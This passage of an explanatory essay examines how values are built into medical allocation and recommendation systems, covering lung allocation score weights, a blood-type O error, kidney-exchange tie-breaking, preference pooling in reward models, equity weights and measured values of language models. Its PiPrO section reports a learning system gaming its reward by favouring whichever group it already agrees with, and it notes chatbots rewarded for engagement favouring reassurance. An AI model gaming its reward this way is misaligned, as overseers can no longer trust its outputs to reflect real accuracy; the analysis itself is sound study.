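| Prior living donor | 5% | 0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Efficiency | 10% | 30 | 3.0 | 90 | 9.0 |
| Total | 100% | | 37.5 | | 37.0 |

Under the 2023 weights, the lungs go first to A. A child under 12 in the more urgent of the two groups for that age would rank above both candidates. The child would get 1.9 points for urgency, 18.6 for later survival and 20 for age, for a total of 40.5 before any points for biology or distance.

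### Fewer deaths on the waiting list

OPTN (2024) compared the first year under the score with the year before. Deaths and removals of candidates who had become too sick fell from 24 to 17 per 100 patient-years of waiting, and transplants rose from 281 to 327. OPTN's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy* adds that survival six months after transplant was unchanged, which gives some reassurance that the score did not just move deaths from the waiting list to the months after surgery.

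The score probably doesn't account for all of the improvement. A ranking rule can't increase the number of donors, although it might reduce the number of lungs that go to waste. In the first six months, according to OPTN (2023), transplants of lungs alone rose from 1,387 to 1,543, and the 156 additional transplants would have prevented some deaths under the old rules too. The simulations had predicted that the transplant rate would fall because less urgent candidates would wait longer. It rose, so something other than the new order of candidates probably contributed. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the new order from the effect of the additional transplants.

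### The error for blood type O

Type O patients can receive lungs only from type O donors, but type O lungs can go to people of any blood type. Among candidates at the same distance, the old rules put those with the donor's blood type ahead of those with a different but compatible type, which reserved many type O lungs for type O patients. The new score replaced this priority with points.

Type O candidates got too few points for their blood type. Blood type had a weight of 5%, and its rating depended on the share of donors a candidate could not use. Type O candidates can use about half of all donors, and because the curve that converted this share into a rating was steep, they got less than half of the 5 points available. A candidate with another blood type could make up 2.5 points with an urgency rating only 10 points higher.

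OPTN's *Lung Transplants Continue to Increase Six Months Post-Implementation of New Lung Policy* reports that transplants for type O patients fell from 646 to 601 in the policy's first six months. If these figures cover the same transplants as the overall totals, type O patients' share fell from 47% to 39%, while transplants for patients with other blood types rose by 27%.

The simulations had predicted an increase for type O patients. In July 2023, the network discovered that the simulations had not screened out incompatible blood types, according to OPTN's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants*. Simulated type O patients could therefore receive lungs that real ones could not, which hid the real patients' disadvantage. The committee had used those simulations to choose the weight for blood type.

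The first monitoring report, covering three months, had revealed the unexpected fall. The committee then proposed giving type O patients the full 5 points and changing the rating curve so that blood type counted more (OPTN, 2023). After a two-week public consultation, the board approved the change on 22 September, and it took effect five days later. The weight stayed at 5%, so the committee could correct the estimate of who was at a disadvantage without changing its judgement about how much blood type should matter.

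In the three months after the correction, lung-only transplants for type O patients rose 11.6%, and waiting-list mortality stayed similar or fell for every blood type, according to OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase*. But the original rule had been in force for more than six months. A group of transplant surgeons later criticised the network for not telling the public more about the error, and the surgeons and the network disagreed about how many patients it had affected (Medical Xpress, 2024).

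### More weight for distance

The weights changed again in 2026. A ranking helps patients only if hospitals and organ recovery organisations follow it. In October 2025, the federal agency that oversees the network reported that more lungs were going to patients out of ranking order. The increase correlated with the new score. According to OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, the board responded by raising the weight on placement efficiency from 10% to 15% and cutting every other weight by about 6%. Urgency and later survival now count for 23.6% each, childhood for 18.9%, biology for 14.2% and prior donation for 4.7%.

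With the same ratings, candidate A now scores 37.1 and candidate B 39.9, so the lungs go to B first. A would need an urgency rating about 12 points higher to regain first place. These figures assume that the candidates' efficiency ratings stay the same, although the board also replaced the two distance scales with a single new one.

The board used an emergency procedure, so the new weights took effect in May 2026, before the public could comment. *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026), a Lung Transplant Foundation campaign against the change, reports that the lung committee voted unanimously against it and that early modelling suggested more waiting-list deaths among high-risk patients who are difficult to match. The comment period closed on 3 July.

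The network expects the change to reduce travel and improve compliance, but not to end out-of-order allocation. It is unclear how much the score caused the problem, since other things may have changed after March 2023. Distance still mattered under the first version. RT Magazine describes a study of 3,917 adult candidates at 61 centres that found fewer effectively available donors in the western United States than in parts of the Midwest and South.

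The 10% weight was one of the weights closest to what the community had asked for. The board replaced it because of evidence about how organisations behaved under the rule, not because a new survey had found different values. The 2020 participants could not have had that evidence. They might have accepted more weight on distance if it made the ranking easier to enforce, but the board didn't ask them before making the change.

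### Kidneys and tie-breaking

The network planned a similar points system for kidneys from deceased donors. In early 2025, the kidney committee was still working on how to reduce the number of unused kidneys and how to define a hard-to-place kidney, according to OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025). The project was paused in July, which frustrated the committee (OPTN, 2025). It was still paused in November, according to that month's minutes (OPTN, 2025), so kidney allocation entered 2026 without the planned points system.

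Researchers have tested a narrower use of public values in *kidney exchange*. A patient whose willing donor is incompatible can swap donors with another patient in the same position, or join a longer cycle of swaps. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that gives the most transplants. Often several sets tie, and the algorithm has to choose one.

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) used public preferences to make that choice. The researchers first asked people which characteristics it was acceptable to use in setting priority, and most rejected race. They then asked participants to choose between pairs of patients who differed only in acceptable characteristics, and used the answers to fit a Bradley–Terry score for each patient profile. The algorithm still maximised the number of transplants and used the scores only to break ties.

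This is a strict priority rule, like the ones for safety described earlier, but the second goal matters more here because transplants come in whole numbers and ties are common. It also limits the damage from badly measured values, since a wrong score can change who gets a kidney but can't reduce the number of transplants. In the lung score, by contrast, every weight trades off against predicted survival.

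In the simulations, the profiles' exact scores mattered little beyond their order. When two equally large sets differ by one patient, the algorithm picks the set with the higher-ranked patient, whether the scores are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.9 and 0.1. The size of the gap matters only when the sets differ by more than one patient. For example, the algorithm picks two patients with scores of 0.6 each over two with scores of 1.0 and 0.1, but it would pick the second pair if the 0.1 were 0.3.

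The effect fell mainly on pairs whose blood types made them hard to match, such as a type O patient with a type A donor. The patient needs a type O kidney, which is in high demand, but the donor offers one that fewer people can use. Many such pairs compete for the few compatible kidneys, so their chances of a match rose or fell significantly with their scores. A tie-breaking rule can therefore matter a great deal to patients who are already at a disadvantage. The researchers present the work as a method and write that a real exchange would need to involve doctors, policy-makers and participants in setting the weights.

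### Answers that change and rules that don't add up

People do not always give the same answer when asked again which patient should get a kidney. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) gave participants the same choices on ten occasions over two weeks, changing the order of the patients and their features, and counted how often each person chose the patient with the same features. The researchers concluded that, because of the instability they found, a system trained on such answers could fail to reflect the values of the people it was meant to represent.

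Ten repetitions are a demanding test, because someone who picks the same patient 95% of the time, independently on each occasion, has only a 60% chance of giving ten identical answers. At 90%, the chance is 35%. As in the treatment surveys, people with stable values will therefore sometimes contradict themselves. If this noise only moves all the scores closer together, their order stays the same and so do most of the tie-breaking decisions, but the result could still change for a patient whose transplant depends on a near tie.

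A stable answer can still be hard to represent as a weight. One participant in the lung exercise put survival first and added that "if that measure is equal then the sickest candidate should have priority". That is a strict priority rule, but participants could answer only with a number from 1 to 9. Another participant objected to the question itself, saying that what mattered was the difference between survival with and without a transplant. Even if both had answered the same way every day for two weeks, the fitted weights would have misrepresented how they decide.

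People also disagree with each other. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) used a model that economists developed for car markets, where buyers' tastes vary. Such a model can describe disagreement better than one shared set of scores, but a kidney exchange must still choose one set of transplants.

### Correcting a published formula

The best defence of a formula like the lung score is that anyone can see its weights, challenge them and propose better ones, so it doesn't have to be right the first time. The type O correction partly supports this, because the network found the error within months and fixed it by changing one curve.

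The formula's blood type curve had been public since 2021, and some people who commented on the proposal wanted blood type to count for less relative to height and antibodies. But the network noticed the error only when it counted transplants by blood type after the rule took effect. The developer of a trained reward model could make the same count for each group of patients, and would have even more reason to, because a neural network has no blood type curve for outsiders to inspect.

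Repairing such a model would be harder, because the developer would have to collect new comparisons or change the training, and either could alter the ranking of patients the fault didn't affect. As a precaution, the developer could publish the model's scores for a fixed set of invented patients before and after every update. Outsiders could then spot a reversal like the one between candidates A and B without understanding the network.

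## Whose preferences count when groups disagree, and what becomes of equity?

The lung committee needed a single set of weights because two patients can't receive the same lungs. Patients with high cholesterol can take different drugs, so they don't need to compromise, but fitting a single reward model to everyone's answers still produces a compromise between them.

Suppose 60% of patients choose treatment X and 40% choose treatment Y. A single Bradley–Terry model fits these choices by scoring X higher than Y by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. A policy trained on that score recommends X to every patient.

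If each patient only picks the treatment she prefers, X's lead of 0.4 in learned reward doesn't depend on how much the choice matters to her. For example, the 60% who prefer X might like it because it means one pill fewer a day, a gain of 0.05 in utility, while X makes the other 40% too sick to work, a loss of 0.40. Giving everyone X instead of Y would then change average utility by 0.6 × 0.05 − 0.4 × 0.40 = −0.13. If the minority lost only 0.01, the change would be +0.026. The vote is 60 to 40 in both cases, so surveying more patients this way wouldn't distinguish them.

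### Pooling as an election

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled preferences over more than two options ranks the options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of options comes up equally often.

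Suppose there is a third treatment, Z. The 60% rank the treatments X, Y, Z, and the 40% rank them Y, Z, X.

| Treatment | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Wins against Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Y now comes first, although 60% of patients still prefer X to Y. The Borda count in effect treats the number of options a person ranks between two treatments as a measure of how strongly they prefer one to the other. The minority ranked Z between Y and X, so their preference for Y over X counts for more. This helps them here, but only because Z was included in the list of options.

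The pooled ranking also depends on how often developers sample each option. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) showed that this is true even with unlimited data, and that DPO has the same problem. If X and Y appear equally often, X ranks first when Z makes up less than a fifth of the sampled options, and Y ranks first when Z makes up more. The paper's real example is a survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric car. "Not too likely" came first in the Borda count, though it was only the second or third choice of each political group, and a modest change in the sampling put a different answer first.

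Voters can also manipulate a Borda count. The majority could get X back by pretending to prefer Z to Y, which would cut Y's average to 40% and raise Z's to 50%, leaving X ahead at 60%. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) discusses random dictatorship, a rule that follows the answers of one person chosen at random and gives nobody a reason to lie. In a clinic, it would give Y to 40% of patients on average, but not necessarily to the ones who want it.

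### Replacing the pooled score

If everyone must have the same policy, Shirali and colleagues argue for maximising the average of the groups' rewards. Protecting whichever group does worst would require comparing scores between groups, which Bradley–Terry scores don't allow because they have no zero point. Suppose option X scores 2 for the first group and 0 for the second, while option Y scores 1 and 3. The lowest score is 0 for X and 1 for Y, so Y looks fairer. Adding 10 to both of the second group's scores changes none of its predicted choices, but the lowest scores become 2 for X and 1 for Y, so X now looks fairer. The average favours Y in both cases.

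Averaging also has a weakness, because it assumes that a point means the same for everyone. Someone who answers erratically because they are tired gets smaller fitted scores, as in the treatment surveys, and so has less influence on the average.

Both papers also prove that no method can, in general, calculate the average from anonymous comparisons, because different mixtures of people can produce the same votes. If developers know that two answers came from the same person, they can estimate how much people differ and partly correct the fit. Shirali and colleagues conclude that developers would have to train individual reward models to use all the data and still reach the right answer, which takes more resources.

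Training a separate model for each group avoids the compromise, since the 60% get X and the 40% get Y. According to the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a model for each person would need more answers than most people will give, so several methods assume that people differ in only a few underlying ways and use a handful of answers to estimate where a new person falls. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) does this with a hidden variable for each user, much as LUQ-Learning infers a patient's weights from a questionnaire.

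Siththaranjan and colleagues keep one model but have it predict a range of scores for each option. In the simpler version, each option has an average μ and a spread σ, and the probability that A beats B is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ converts its argument into a probability using the standard bell curve. A wide spread means that something missing from the data, such as who was answering, affects how people judge the option.

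They tested the idea on chatbot comparisons. Half the raters had picked the more helpful answer and half the less harmful one, but the model's training data didn't show which. The visible text explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined, and this lower figure revealed the conflict. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one 25.1% of the time. The rate was 13.4% for a version that predicted a range of scores for each answer and ranked answers by the bottom of that range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was only slightly lower, at 66.2% compared with 68.2%.

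Ranking by the bottom of the range is better suited to screening out harmful chatbot answers than to choosing treatments. Like the robust policy in LUQ-Learning, it favours options whose results vary little, so it can rank a treatment low even if half of patients would much prefer it. In medicine, a wide range is mainly a reason to ask each patient what she wants.

### Patients and doctors choosing the same drug

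In *Patient versus physician preferences for lipid‐lowering drug therapy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran a discrete choice experiment on cholesterol drugs with 708 patients and 507 physicians in China. They excluded people who rushed or contradicted themselves on a repeated question, leaving 627 patients and 420 physicians. The table shows each feature's relative importance, calculated as the gap in score between its best and worst levels as a share of the total of these gaps across all features.

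| Feature | Patients | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of liver damage (0–5%) | 23.6% | 26.0% |
| Pill or injection | 19.2% | 7.7% |
| How often to take it (daily to monthly) | 18.8% | 6.0% |
| Fall in LDL cholesterol (10–60%) | 14.4% | 33.5% |
| Monthly cost (0–200 yuan) | 14.1% | 10.8% |
| Risk of muscle disease (0–5%) | 9.9% | 16.1% |

These differences can change a recommendation. Suppose a daily pill cuts LDL cholesterol by 35% and a fortnightly injection cuts it by 60%, with the same cost and side effects. With the average patient's fitted weights, the pill scores 0.82 and the injection 0.43, so the logit formula predicts that she will choose the injection 40% of the time. With the average physician's weights, the pill scores 0.39 and the injection 1.07, and the predicted figure is 66%. If a reward model were fitted to equal numbers of patients and physicians, the injection would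 win 53% of comparisons, and the model would recommend it to patients who, on average, would rather have the pill.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that patients may care less about LDL because they don't know how much it contributes to heart disease, so this disagreement may not be a clash of values. The survey described a fall in cholesterol but not the number of heart attacks it prevents, so respondents had to judge that benefit themselves. If patients underestimated it, better information would move their answers towards the physicians', but it wouldn't change a dislike of needles.

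The averages also hide divisions within each group. For 18% of patients, the choice between pill and injection made up half of the total importance. Another 65% cared most about liver damage and how often they had to take the drug, and the remaining 16% about liver damage and cost. The largest class of physicians, 63% of them, also put liver damage first and frequency second, so many doctors had more in common with most patients than the table suggests. Of the patient characteristics the researchers compared, only age and self-rated health differed detectably between the three patient classes, so a system couldn't reliably guess a patient's class from her record.

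A newer experiment on diabetes drugs found a larger gap over money. Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Is There Any Difference in Preferences Between Patients and Physicians?*, surveyed 1,784 Chinese patients and 168 physicians. Cost had a relative importance of 31.6% for patients, more than twice that of any other feature, while physicians put the risk of low blood sugar first. Their choices implied that patients would pay 277 yuan a month for a drug that also protects the heart, and that physicians considered 864 yuan reasonable. The largest class of patients, 31%, cared mainly about cost, and rural patients were more likely to belong to it.

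### Letting an algorithm set the balance

Templin and colleagues propose to represent patients and clinicians separately and learn how much weight each should get. Their method, PiPrO, starts with two numerical summaries of the same case, one from a community point of view and one from a physician's. A small network turns each into a score, and the system combines them:

combined score = α × community score + (1 − α) × physician score

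The result becomes a predicted probability of an outcome, such as a patient taking her medicine. At α = 1 only the community score counts, and at α = 0 only the physician score does.

Templin and colleagues tested this on 10,000 simulated cases, using a language model to generate the text behind the summaries. Simulated community members gave feedback on every case, but some of it was flipped at random. Simulated physicians gave feedback on only some cases and leaned towards saying the patient would take the medicine. The network learned from the true outcomes. After a warm-up period, the system used reinforcement learning to adjust α, with a reward for agreeing with the two groups' feedback.

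As expected, the learned α moved away from whichever group had the less reliable feedback. But it tended to move almost to 0 or 1 when only one group's feedback was poor, and stayed near 0.5 when both groups' feedback was poor. The researchers also tried a series of fixed values, and prediction error was lowest between about 0.4 and 0.6 in all four conditions tested.

The design of the reward probably explains the extreme values of α. The same α that mixes the scores also sets how much each group's agreement counts. If the recommendations match the community's feedback 90% of the time and the physicians' 80%, the reward is 0.85 at α = 0.5 and 0.90 at α = 1. The system can therefore raise its reward without improving its predictions, by counting only the group its recommendations match more often. A mild penalty for extreme values wasn't enough to prevent this. Mixing the scores can, however,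 reduce prediction error, because their errors partly cancel. If the errors are independent and equally large, an even mix halves the expected squared error.

So α measures endorsement, and a system can receive more endorsement while predicting the outcome less well. A developer who wants accurate predictions should choose α by testing it against recorded outcomes.

That still wouldn't settle whose preferences should count. In the simulation, both groups report whether the patient takes her medicine, so if they disagree, one of them is wrong. But a patient who prefers the pill and a doctor who prefers the injection may both be right about the facts. The correct α for them can't be determined from any outcome in the records, so someone has to choose it and defend the choice.

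### Equity in the label and the sample

Even a system that uses no preference data can favour one group through the quantity it predicts. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial tool that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The paper cites industry estimates that health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. The tool it studied predicted each patient's health costs and used them as a stand-in for need.

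Black patients with the same score as White patients were considerably sicker, because unequal access to care meant less money was spent on them. Suppose one group gets only 70% of the care that equally ill people in another group get. If the programme admits patients with predicted costs above $8,000, members of the first group must need about $11,400 of care to qualify. Predicting cost more accurately would not correct this error. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

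The manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a different label, which combined predicted costs with predicted health. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that this cut the bias by 86% on one measure. Developers may be able to find such a problem without a national dataset. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that 1,024 patients were enough to identify the least biased of three possible labels for this task.

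Patients' choices can also be biased labels. A rural patient who picks the cheaper diabetes drug may be responding to her budget as well as her values. A reward model trained only on which drug patients picked could give too little weight to heart health for rural patients, and would then keep recommending the weaker drug even after the price of the better one fell. Including cost as a separate feature, as Xiang and colleagues did, lets researchers predict what a patient would choose if the two drugs cost the same.

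*Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that the demographic mix of raters can change a trained model's behaviour, and that majority voting can under-represent some groups. In the cholesterol survey, only about 2% of the patients were over 60, although those aged 50 and above ranked the features in the same order as the rest. Researchers can reweight a skewed sample. If rural patients make up 40% of the population but 10% of respondents, each of their answers counts four times. This corrects the vote count but adds noise. Even a perfectly representative sample that splits 60 to 40 in favour of X still produces a pooled model that recommends X to everyone.

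### Giving some people's health more weight

Designers can also include equity in the objective. *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (Asaria, Griffin and Cookson, 2015) is a tutorial on the method of the same name. The method first estimates how much health each social group would have under each option, then judges the options by both total health and how unequally it is distributed.

Suppose a health service can afford one of two programmes. Programme U would add 10 healthy years in a poorer group and 30 in a richer one, while programme T would add 25 and 10. U adds more in total, 40 years against 35. If a year in the poorer group counts w times as much as a year in the richer one, U is worth 10w + 30 and T is worth 25w + 10, so T is better when w is above 1.33.

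Analysts often derive w from a single number, ε (epsilon), for how much a society dislikes inequality. They replace an unequal distribution with the equal one that would be just as good:

equivalent level = (average of h^(1 − ε))^(1 / (1 − ε))

Here h is each person's lifetime health, and ε can be any positive number except 1, which needs a separate formula. If the poorer group expects 60 healthy years and the richer group, of the same size, expects 70, the average is 65. When ε is 2, the equivalent level is 64.6, so this society would give up about 0.4 years per person for equality. For small gains, the formula gives the poorer group a weight of w = (70/60)^ε.

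The choice of ε can decide the result. *The Conventional Cost‐Effectiveness and Distributional Cost‐Effectiveness of Semaglutide for Obesity Treatment* notes that the United States has no established value and that earlier literature suggests 0.5 to 3.0. In the example, the low end of that range gives a weight of 1.08, which favours U, and the high end gives 1.59, which favours T. *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England* estimated ε at 10.95, which would make one healthy year in the poorer group worth 5.4 in the richer one. The English study applied its estimate to reminders for bowel cancer screening. A universal reminder was more cost-effective on average, but a reminder aimed at the most deprived was the better option for any ε above 8.

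In many cases the weight makes no difference, because a programme that improves both total health and equality is preferred at every positive ε. *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Comes of Age* (Cookson, Griffin and colleagues, 2021) discusses a review of 54 studies, of which 78% reported that the programme reduced inequality and 6% that it increased it, though Cookson and colleagues suspect publication bias.

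### Equity weights or the patient's own wishes?

Supporters of equity weights can point out that an unweighted total also involves a judgement, because it gives every healthy year a weight of 1 no matter how little health the recipient has had. Many people reject that judgement. *Contributions of decision science to ethical priority-setting in climate and health research* cites a review in which most respondents would give up some total health for a more equal distribution. Publishing the weights also lets the people they disadvantage object, as the public could with the lung score.

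The case for following each patient's wishes is that she has to live with the treatment, and her preferences may differ from her group's average. Suppose a designer notices that patients in poor areas die younger and, to help them, raises the weight on survival for all of them. A woman from one of these areas who has head and neck cancer and would rather avoid severe mucositis would then get docetaxel because of where she lives, with the designer's priorities replacing her own.

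The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a proper equity weight applies to a person's health as a whole. When a decision affects only one patient, the weight multiplies the score of every treatment by the same number, so her best option stays the same. The weight matters when patients compete for a budget, a place in a programme or an organ. A health service could use equity weights to decide which drugs to pay for and let each patient choose among them.

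This division fails when her choice uses up something others need. If the injection costs the service ten times as much as the pill, giving it to her leaves less money for other patients, however strong her preference. Following preferences alone also favours people who can easily state them. A patient who speaks the clinic's language and has time for a long questionnaire would get treatment that fits her better than a patient who doesn't.

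### The values language models already apply

A hospital that installs a general language model adopts its priorities, whether or not anyone chose them. Chandak and colleagues also put each of their 50 dilemmas to 12 models, ten times per model, and inferred how much weight the models and the physicians placed on autonomy, justice, avoiding harm and acting in the patient's interest. Equal weights would be 25% each. The weight on autonomy was 43.7% for the physicians as a group and between 6.1% and 12.8% for four models, GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro.

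The other eight models were no further from the physicians' overall profile than 95% of individual physicians were. But each model was far more consistent than the physicians as a group. On a case that split the doctors 55 to 45, a typical model gave the same recommendation nearly every time. Patients who see different doctors will sometimes hear the other view, but a hospital that relies on one model would give nearly all of them the same recommendation. The models usually discussed values on both sides before choosing, which could make a fixed leaning harder to notice.

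The ranking of the models is more reliable than the exact percentages. When other physicians relabelled which values each option served, the top value changed for 6 of the 12 models, but the order of the models by distance from the physicians stayed much the same. OpenAI partly funded the study, and its model was one of the four outliers. The physicians came mainly from US academic centres, so the 43.7% figure describes that group and is not a target. Patients might want more or less weight on autonomy. Newer versions of the models may behave differently.

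*The Value Sensitivity Gap* measured what models recommend when the patient expresses no preference. On a scale from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive), GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. Stating a preference moved the models' ratings by 0.5 to 1.1 points on average, less than the 1.5-point gap between GPT-5.2 and the other two models. A hospital's choice of model could therefore affect the advice more than the patient's stated preference does. The models rated their own recommendations, and the comparison is based on two cases.

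A model's rankings can correlate strongly with experts' judgements even if the model weighs a specific risk differently. In *What do LLMs value?*, Chandak, Healey and colleagues (2026) asked five commercial models to compare glucose records from simulated people with type 1 diabetes. The newer models' rankings correlated strongly with an index based on clinicians' judgements. But when the researchers varied the records slightly, some models weighed mildly low and mildly high glucose differently from the index. Someone who has fainted from low glucose would want to know about that difference.

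### Hospitals, insurers and vendors

Those who buy and build these systems have their own goals. *Medical AI's cost-benefit dilemma* (Owens and Bettelheim, 2026) describes lawsuits over tools that predict how long patients need rehabilitation. Patients and families accuse UnitedHealth of using one, nH Predict, in place of physicians to decide when care should end. The company denies using it in coverage decisions. Humana faces a similar lawsuit for allegedly imposing a standard recovery time on people who recover more slowly.

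An insurer's interest could enter a reward as an ordinary cost term. At $100,000 per healthy year, the threshold in the semaglutide study, a $2,000 week of rehabilitation is worth paying for if it adds at least 0.02 healthy years, or about a week. If an insurer counted each of its own dollars twice, the rehabilitation would have to add about two healthy weeks. The formula looks the same whether the weight on cost came from a public debate or from a finance department. A hospital that earns money from each procedure might instead bias the reward towards too much treatment.

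Leaving cost out isn't neutral either. Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, argues that a system that does everything possible for each patient would bankrupt the country, while one that puts cost-effectiveness first would revive fears of "death panels". He also warns that companies build consumer chatbots to keep people using them. A reward for long conversations could favour reassuring users over telling them to see a doctor.

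Wachter proposes showing clinicians several recommendations and the trade-offs of each. That helps if the options and trade-offs are presented honestly, but whoever sets the reward can still decide which options appear. A regulator could test for this by entering the same fictional patient's data several times, changing only who pays and how much. If a week of rehabilitation disappears from the list when the insurer has to pay more for it, cost is affecting the advice, and the regulator can ask the insurer to publish the weight it gives to cost.
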